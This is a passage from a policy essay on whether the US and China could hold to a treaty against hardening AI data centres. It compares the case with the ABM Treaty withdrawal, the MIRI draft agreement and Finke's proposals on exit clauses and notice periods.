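| Stopping drones and missiles | Interceptors and electronic jamming | Nets and electronic jamming |
| Strengthening the site | Blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling | Shock protection for servers, power and cooling |
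| Hiding | None reported | Camouflage |

The Emirati plan comes close to what Hendrycks and colleagues hoped states would promise not to do. It involves American companies and chips, but the buildings would stand outside US and Chinese territory, so a ban covering only the parties' own territory would not apply to them.

In 2025 Hendrycks and his co-authors described underground construction as slow and ruinously expensive. Russian estimates for simpler protection are much lower. Roman Chustuzian, an investment director quoted by TechRadar, said that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections might add 5% to 10% to the cost of a site, while a successful strike could destroy 87% of its value. The two estimates cover different kinds of protection. A net that stops a small drone would do nothing against a hypersonic missile, and the Russian figure does not include a bunker for a very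 large AI site. But the estimates suggest that protection against a weaker enemy is affordable now, even if protection against a major power is not.

Private operators can do some of this. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute suggests screens around generators and ventilation equipment, and systems that detect approaching aircraft. Stopping a drone is harder, because aviation law generally forbids companies to jam drones or shoot them down without official permission. Any serious defence against air attack would therefore need government approval, so a rival would have reason to treat it as state policy.

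## Whether outside threats could justify hardening AI data centres

Suppose that the United States and China had promised each other not to harden their AI data centres, in a treaty with the same exit clause as the ABM Treaty. Suppose too that a third country's drones had begun to hit data centres, as Iranian and Ukrainian drones did in 2026. Either government could then argue as follows:

1. Outsiders are attacking data centres and may attack ours.
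2. The treaty forbids us to protect them.
3. Losing them would jeopardize our supreme interests.
4. We are therefore withdrawing, or we are staying in and claiming an exception for protection against outsiders.

The United States reasoned in much the same way in December 2001, when it wanted to protect cities from missiles rather than data centres from drones. In both cases the outside danger is real, the protection would also weaken something the treaty partner relies on, and the exit clause lets each government decide for itself whether the threat justifies leaving. The cases are similar enough that a government's lawyers would cite the precedent, but some of the four claims are weaker than others.

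### Testing the four claims

The danger from outsiders is easier to prove than it was in 2001, because attackers have already hit data centres, whereas nobody had ever fired a long-range missile at the United States. Damaging a data centre also takes far fewer resources than building an ICBM. In June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. A terrorist group might copy that kind of attack, though it could not have copied the missile programmes that Bush cited.

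None of the recorded strikes hit the United States or China, which weakens the case that outside threats justify hardening data centres there. An American government would have to point to attacks on other countries or on American companies' sites abroad, and a treaty limited to the parties' own territory would not stop it from protecting those sites.

Whether a treaty forbids the necessary protection depends on its wording. Article I of the ABM Treaty left little doubt that even a small defence against a third party was banned. The published proposals for data centres, including the one by Hendrycks and Khoja, are much vaguer. If nets and drone jammers are allowed, a government that needs nothing more has no reason to leave. To justify leaving, a government would have to show that the permitted measures were not enough. The US administration struggled to show this in 2001, since its own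 missile defence chief had said that the necessary scheduled tests could go ahead under the ABM Treaty.

A government would find it awkward to claim that threats to its data centres jeopardise its supreme interests. Losing a commercial data centre is expensive and disruptive, but the Emirates and Bahrain both survived it. The claim is more convincing for the few sites that train a country's most advanced models, if the government believes that national power depends on them. But announcing this would also confirm its rival's fears. Bush could call American cities precious without alarming Russia, because cities do not threaten anyone, whereas a data centre vital enough to justify leaving a treaty may be one that the rival wanted to be able to disable.

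A government could lawfully withdraw from an AI treaty if it gave proper notice and stated its reasons in good faith. An exception for outside threats would be harder to justify. The ABM Treaty had no such exception, and a Justice Department lawyer who proposed in 2001 that the president could suspend selected articles acknowledged that doing so might break international law. If a state hardened its data centres while claiming to remain in the treaty, its partner would have grounds to treat this as a breach and harden its own.

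### What the treaty partner would lose

After the American withdrawal, Russia still had far more warheads than American interceptors could stop. A government that relied on being able to disable its rival's AI projects would have a much smaller margin over its rival's defences.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) suggests that the United States might keep developing AI under Chinese attack by moving the work into hardened underground data centres, or by using distributed training, which spreads one training run across many sites. Delaney also gives reasons to think China would keep some leverage. Computing power is concentrated in a few places, and protecting it would take money and time, during which China might catch up. China might also plant malicious code in American models, or claim that it had, so that the American government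 could not trust them. As a last resort, China could set off a nuclear explosion high above the country, which would damage the power grid and electronics over a wide area.

Even if data centres were hardened, a major power could still disrupt a rival's AI with nuclear weapons. But a threat to use them against a computing project is much harder to believe than a threat to hack it. If hardening removed every option short of nuclear war, the treaty partner would lose most of what the agreement gave it.

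There is also less certainty that the agreement was worth much in the first place. Delaney puts the chance that the fear or practice of sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months at about 25%. That figure comes from multiplying three estimates:

- a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless;
- a 60% chance that it would then act to prevent this;
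- a 60% chance that the United States would then back down.

These are one analyst's guesses, but few people in 1972 would have put the chance of nuclear retaliation so low. Hardening could entirely end any restraint that sabotage was placing on both governments, but it does little harm to stability if sabotage was never going to restrain anyone.

A notice period would also be riskier here than it was under the ABM Treaty. Russia had no reason to attack during the six months after the US gave notice in December 2001, because Russian missiles would work as well afterwards as before. A government that expected to lose its ability to disable a rival's data centres would have a reason to use that ability before the protection was ready, and the notice period meant to let it adjust its forces would also give it time to strike.

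The time it would have depends on the type of protection. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites 12 months as the fastest construction schedule for an AI data centre that uses a gigawatt of electricity. If building underground takes three to five times as long, as Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, a site of that size would take three to five years, and the digging would be visible to satellites. Air defence batteries can travel by road or cargo plane and might be in position within weeks.

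### Who owns the sites, and who attacked them

A government that wanted missile interceptors in 2001 had to build them itself. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, draw on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison to point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are driving AI. A ban on hardening would therefore restrict what companies could do to their own buildings, and the government would need a domestic law to enforce it. Congress passed such a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies. But unlike chemical companies, which gave up a product, AI companies would be giving up protection for their staff and property.

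Private ownership of data centres would cause trouble. A company might strengthen a roof to satisfy its insurers and unintentionally raise suspicions in Beijing, and companies that had lost a data centre would lobby hard for the government to leave the agreement. ARI (2026), a report from an American group that campaigns on AI policy, argues that the AI sector lacks protection standards to match its importance because the United States does not formally treat it as critical infrastructure. Pressure for such standards already exists, even without an attack on American soil.

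Satellites can detect where an ICBM was launched, but it may be much harder to identify who sabotaged a power line or launched a drone from a parked truck. A rival could hide its own sabotage behind a third party, and a government that already wanted to harden its sites could blame outsiders for an attack without knowing who carried it out. The 2001 notice also left its third parties unnamed, but nobody had to identify an attacker.

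### Stopping 10 weapons and not 100

The following numbers are invented. An outsider has 10 weapons that can reach a data centre, and the rival has 100. Five hits disable the site. The owner can bury the site or install a defence that stops the first 20 incoming weapons. The rival may use its whole arsenal, or only 10 weapons if it wants to stop short of all-out war.

| Protection | Outsider fires 10 | Rival fires 100 | Rival fires only 10 |
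|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hits, site lost | 100 hits, site lost | 10 hits, site lost |
| Defence that stops 20 | No hits, site survives | 80 hits, site lost | No hits, site survives |
| Burial too deep for any of these weapons | Site survives | Site survives | Site survives |
| Shallower burial that only 10 of the rival's weapons can penetrate | Site survives | 10 effective hits, site lost | 10 effective hits, site lost |
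| Shallower burial and the defence together | Site survives | About 8 effective hits, site lost | Site survives |

The defence looks like an ideal limited measure because it completely defeats the outsider's attack but hardly weakens the rival's full attack. To save the site from the outsider, it has to stop at least 6 of the outsider's 10 weapons, so that no more than 4 hit. To leave the rival's full arsenal effective, it can stop no more than 95 of the rival's 100 weapons, so that at least 5 still hit. Any defence that stops between 6 and 95 weapons meets both conditions.

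Suppose the outsider fires *O* weapons, the rival fires *R*, and *h* hits are enough to disable the site. A defence that stops *D* weapons protects against the outsider but not the rival if *O* − *h* < *D* ≤ *R* − *h*. Such a *D* exists whenever the rival fires more weapons than the outsider.

The last column of the table shows the difficulty, which is that a defence must be judged against the number of weapons the rival would actually fire, not the number it owns. That number may be small, because missiles are a last resort under MAIM. If the rival would risk firing 30 weapons, a defence that stops anywhere from 6 to 25 would block the outsider and still let the rival through. If the rival would risk only 10, no defence can do both. The 20-weapon defence would then leave the rival to choose between doing nothing and launching a large attack on a nuclear power. Russian planners had a similar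 worry about American interceptors.

Deep burial protects the site from both the outsider and the rival, so a government could not credibly present it as a measure against the outsider alone. The bottom row, which combines shallower burial with the defence, is harder to judge. Either measure alone leaves the rival able to destroy the site in a full attack. The combination does too if the defence cannot tell the ten penetrating weapons from the other 90, because it then stops only about a fifth of each group. If its radars can tell them apart, it can use its 20 shots on the ten penetrating weapons, and the site survives even a full attack. The two measures may therefore be unacceptable together even if each is acceptable alone.

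### Sorting the protective measures

Some real measures are much easier to reconcile with a rival's interests than others.

| Measure | Effect on outsiders | Effect on the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, nets and screens | Stop intruders and small drones | None on missiles; hinder covert sabotage |
| Short-range air defence | Stops a small attack | Stops a limited strike but not a large one |
| Spare power and cooling | Shorten the interruption | Raise the number of hits needed |
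| Copies of trained models elsewhere | Save work already done | Let the rival delay a project but not erase it |
| Spreading out | Limits the damage | Depends on the number of sites |
| Deep burial | Defeats nearly all attacks | May defeat every conventional attack |
| Very strong cybersecurity | Keeps out criminals and terrorists | Shuts out spies and hackers |
| Concealment | Hides the site from weak attackers | Hinders inspection as well as attack |

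Whether spreading data centres out is tolerable depends on how many sites there are. If an owner has ten sites and each takes five hits to destroy, an outsider with 10 weapons could destroy two of them, while a rival with 100 could destroy them all. If the owner had 40 sites, the rival could destroy only half. By this standard, the Emirati government's plan to replace one campus with several sites would be tolerable, but a network of hundreds of small sites would not.

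Cybersecurity against outside threats also tends to keep out the rival, because the owner cannot easily choose whom to let in. Delaney suggests that people who want to keep AI projects open to sabotage should oppose "cybersecurity level 5", the level meant to withstand the most capable state hackers. This would make the models easier for the rival, and perhaps for others, to steal. Inspections could make stronger security easier for the rival to accept, since they reduce its need for spies. But inspections replace only the rival's ability to see what is happening in a data centre, not its ability to stop it.

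### What draft AI treaties say about leaving

The published drafts of AI treaties concentrate on limiting AI development and address fortification only indirectly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most useful for comparison. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. The agreement would ban training runs above a set amount of computation. Within 120 days, each party would also have to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move them into monitored facilities. Companies could keep ownership of the chips.

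The MIRI draft would gather chips into facilities partly to make them easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. It therefore depends on the facilities being vulnerable in some way, but its article on them does not forbid a party to fortify them. The article does ban deliberate concealment from other parties' satellites, in wording borrowed from the ABM Treaty. An appendix recommends that governments improve the security of AI projects against terrorists and rogue states, and avoid building secret data centres.

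The exit clause copies Article XV of the ABM Treaty almost word for word, including the "extraordinary events" and the "supreme interests", but the notice period is 12 months. During those months, the departing state must hand over its large groups of chips and advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently inoperable, under the supervision of other parties. The ABM Treaty had no such requirement. After the state leaves, the remaining parties may still take "Protective Actions" against it, from cyberattacks to military strikes, if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

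A government that wanted to leave this agreement to protect its data centres from outsiders would first have to give up the chips inside them. If it complied, outside threats would no longer give it a reason to leave. The drafters admit that holding a departing state to such terms is "challenging" and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

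*Article XV* of a closely related draft, on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same clause and notice period. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law" and presents the text as an illustration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the MIRI draft, acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

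Finke imagines that NATO members and China have agreed to limit the computation used to train AI models, and that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit. He thinks the parties should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. Companies have built a large AI data centre in as little as four months, so he recommends four months' notice. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because of the disputes over the American and North Korean exits.

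| | ABM Treaty | MIRI draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited | Five years, which the parties may extend by two |
| Ground for leaving | Extraordinary events that jeopardize supreme interests | The same | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | Six months | 12 months | Four months |
| Duties before leaving | Keep to the treaty | Give up or disable AI chips and chip-making equipment | Keep to the agreement |
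| Position after leaving | Free to build | Open to sabotage or attack if it pursues superintelligence | Free to build |

Finke also thinks that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the parties might count as a fundamental change of circumstances, a separate ground for ending a treaty under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. This seems doubtful, because Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and Finke foresees this one in the same paper. The same objection would apply to drone attacks on data centres if governments negotiated the treaty after 2026.

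Under the MIRI draft, parties can respond to an outsider's AI programme with Protective Actions against that country, and according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on countries that never joined. But an outsider that bombs a party's data centres is doing something different from building superintelligence, and if anything is doing what the other parties reserve the right to do to that party themselves.

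### Could better drafting help?

Negotiators could list the protections that each party may build. The ABM Treaty similarly permitted limited interceptor sites and allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of each party's territory, facing outward. A list for data centres could permit guards, nets, fire protection, spare generators and jammers for small drones, and forbid deep burial and concealment. Companies would know what they could build, and no government could use the need for a permitted protection as a reason to leave the agreement.

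A list cannot easily handle combinations such as the burial and defence in the example, or protection from a data centre's surroundings. A site near an air base benefits from the base's missiles, and a national shield such as Golden Dome would cover every data centre beneath it without anyone hardening a building. A list would also go out of date. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change certain limits at once when delay would be dangerous, but after 30 days the change needs approval from an executive council whose members each have a veto. Negotiators could adopt this rule for emergency protection during an attack. It would suit a jammer, which the owner can remove after 30 days, but not a bunker.

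A treaty could also limit defences to the strength needed against outsiders' weapons. The 1997 agreements on shorter-range missile defences did this with speed limits on test targets, and a data centre treaty could cap each site at 20 interceptors. The cap might hold for a few years. But if the outsider in the example increased its arsenal from 10 weapons to 60, the owner would need defences that could stop at least 56, and a rival prepared to fire 60 could then no longer destroy the site. The owner would ask for a higher cap, and the rival could refuse, as Russia refused Clinton's amendment. An owner with ten sites could also move all 200 interceptors to one of them, which would be enough to stop the rival's whole arsenal. The ABM Treaty banned mobile systems for this reason, but most modern air defences are mobile.

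The two governments could protect the sites together, with joint crews operating the defences so that neither government could use them against the other, as in the joint missile defence that Yeltsin proposed in 1992. But a joint crew would have only minutes to decide whether to fire, and no government would want a rival's officers beside its most secret AI project. The MIRI proposal suggests another form of shared control, in which parties move important AI infrastructure to third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew. Recent experience counts against this, since Amazon's data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain were within Iran's reach because they were in third countries.

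The same drafters raise a more promising idea. American and Chinese officials could install "mutual killswitches" in each other's large groups of chips, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's. Chips could also be made to require regular approval from several governments to keep working. If a switch like this worked, the parties could let each other bury and defend their data centres as much as they liked, because the defences would stop outsiders' weapons without blocking the rival's signal. Nothing comparable was possible in 1972, since a warhead had to get through the defence to have any effect.

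The off-switch technology is not ready. The drafters cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls able to resist a capable state that feared being caught, and they know of no significant progress since. A state that physically held the chips could keep looking for ways to disable the switch, and chips without a switch would not be covered. Hackers working for an outsider might also find the switch and use it. And a government could shut down the other's chips in an unrelated crisis, halting banks and hospitals along with AI research.

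A longer notice period, with a freeze on building until it ends, would give the partner more warning. American crews started work on the silos at Fort Greely within days of the ABM Treaty's end, and a year's notice would have delayed them by six months. But by Finke's reasoning, the more urgent the outside threat, the shorter the notice a government will accept. Few governments would leave their data centres undefended for a year while they were being bombed, so a freeze would need an exception for temporary protection, and the parties would again have to decide what to permit. Longer notice would also give the partner more time in which it might be tempted to strike.

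A duty to consult before giving notice would let the other party see the evidence and propose alternatives, such as joint pressure on the outsider. The American draft of July 1963 contained this duty, but the final test ban did not. The MIRI draft sets deadlines for a different kind of consultation, about suspected violations. A party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and respond within five days. But governments can consult without any intention of changing their minds. American and Russian officials talked for most of 2001, and according to Rumsfeld, much of the discussion was about how to leave together.

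Finally, the treaty could name the events that justify leaving. A clause might allow withdrawal only if a non-party physically attacked a declared AI data centre in the departing state's territory, inspectors confirmed the attack, and the state gave notice within a fixed time. Harriman's team wrote a similar clause in 1963 to cover a nuclear test by "any other state". The data centre clause would rule out reliance on forecasts, including most of what the United States cited in 2001. But it would force a government to wait until someone had attacked it, which few would accept for their most valuable sites. An outsider, or a proxy for one of the parties, could also break up the agreement with a single drone.

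Named events might work better as triggers for a limited right to protect data centres than for a right to leave the treaty. After a confirmed attack, the state could install defences against the type of weapon used, and the treaty would remain in force. This would not satisfy a government that wanted to be rid of the treaty, but it would remove that government's most defensible reason for leaving.

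### Can any wording hold a determined state?

There is a strong case that drafting makes little difference. No partner or court stopped any government that gave notice of leaving the treaties discussed earlier. States insist on judging their own supreme interests, and a treaty that denied them this right might attract fewer signatures. Finke adds that a state with too little freedom to leave is more likely to stay and cheat. The MIRI draft has the harshest exit terms, but even its drafters admit that no agreement can prevent a party from taking whatever action it thinks necessary for its security. If a government refused to hand over its chips, the others would have to choose between accepting this and attacking a state that might have nuclear weapons.

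Few governments are as determined as this objection suggests. The Bush administration argued for most of a year before it gave notice, and Powell wanted to keep the treaty as long as American activities fitted within it. The treaty's text mattered in that argument, as Rumsfeld postponed tests because of it and Rood used it to argue against amendments. If the treaty had already allowed a small defence against third parties, those who wanted to stay would have had a better case, and those who wanted to leave would have had to explain why they needed more. They might still have won, because Cheney, Rumsfeld and Bolton wanted freedom from limits in general, and permission to build 100 interceptors would not have given them that.

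A treaty can also require practical arrangements before a government decides to leave. A party that has already placed its chips in a few declared sites, admitted inspectors and installed a working shutdown switch cannot undo all this on the day it gives notice. Unlike a written promise, these arrangements would last for some time after a change of policy. They would be harder to negotiate than an exit clause, because the United States and China would have to trust each other's engineers with access to their most valuable technology.
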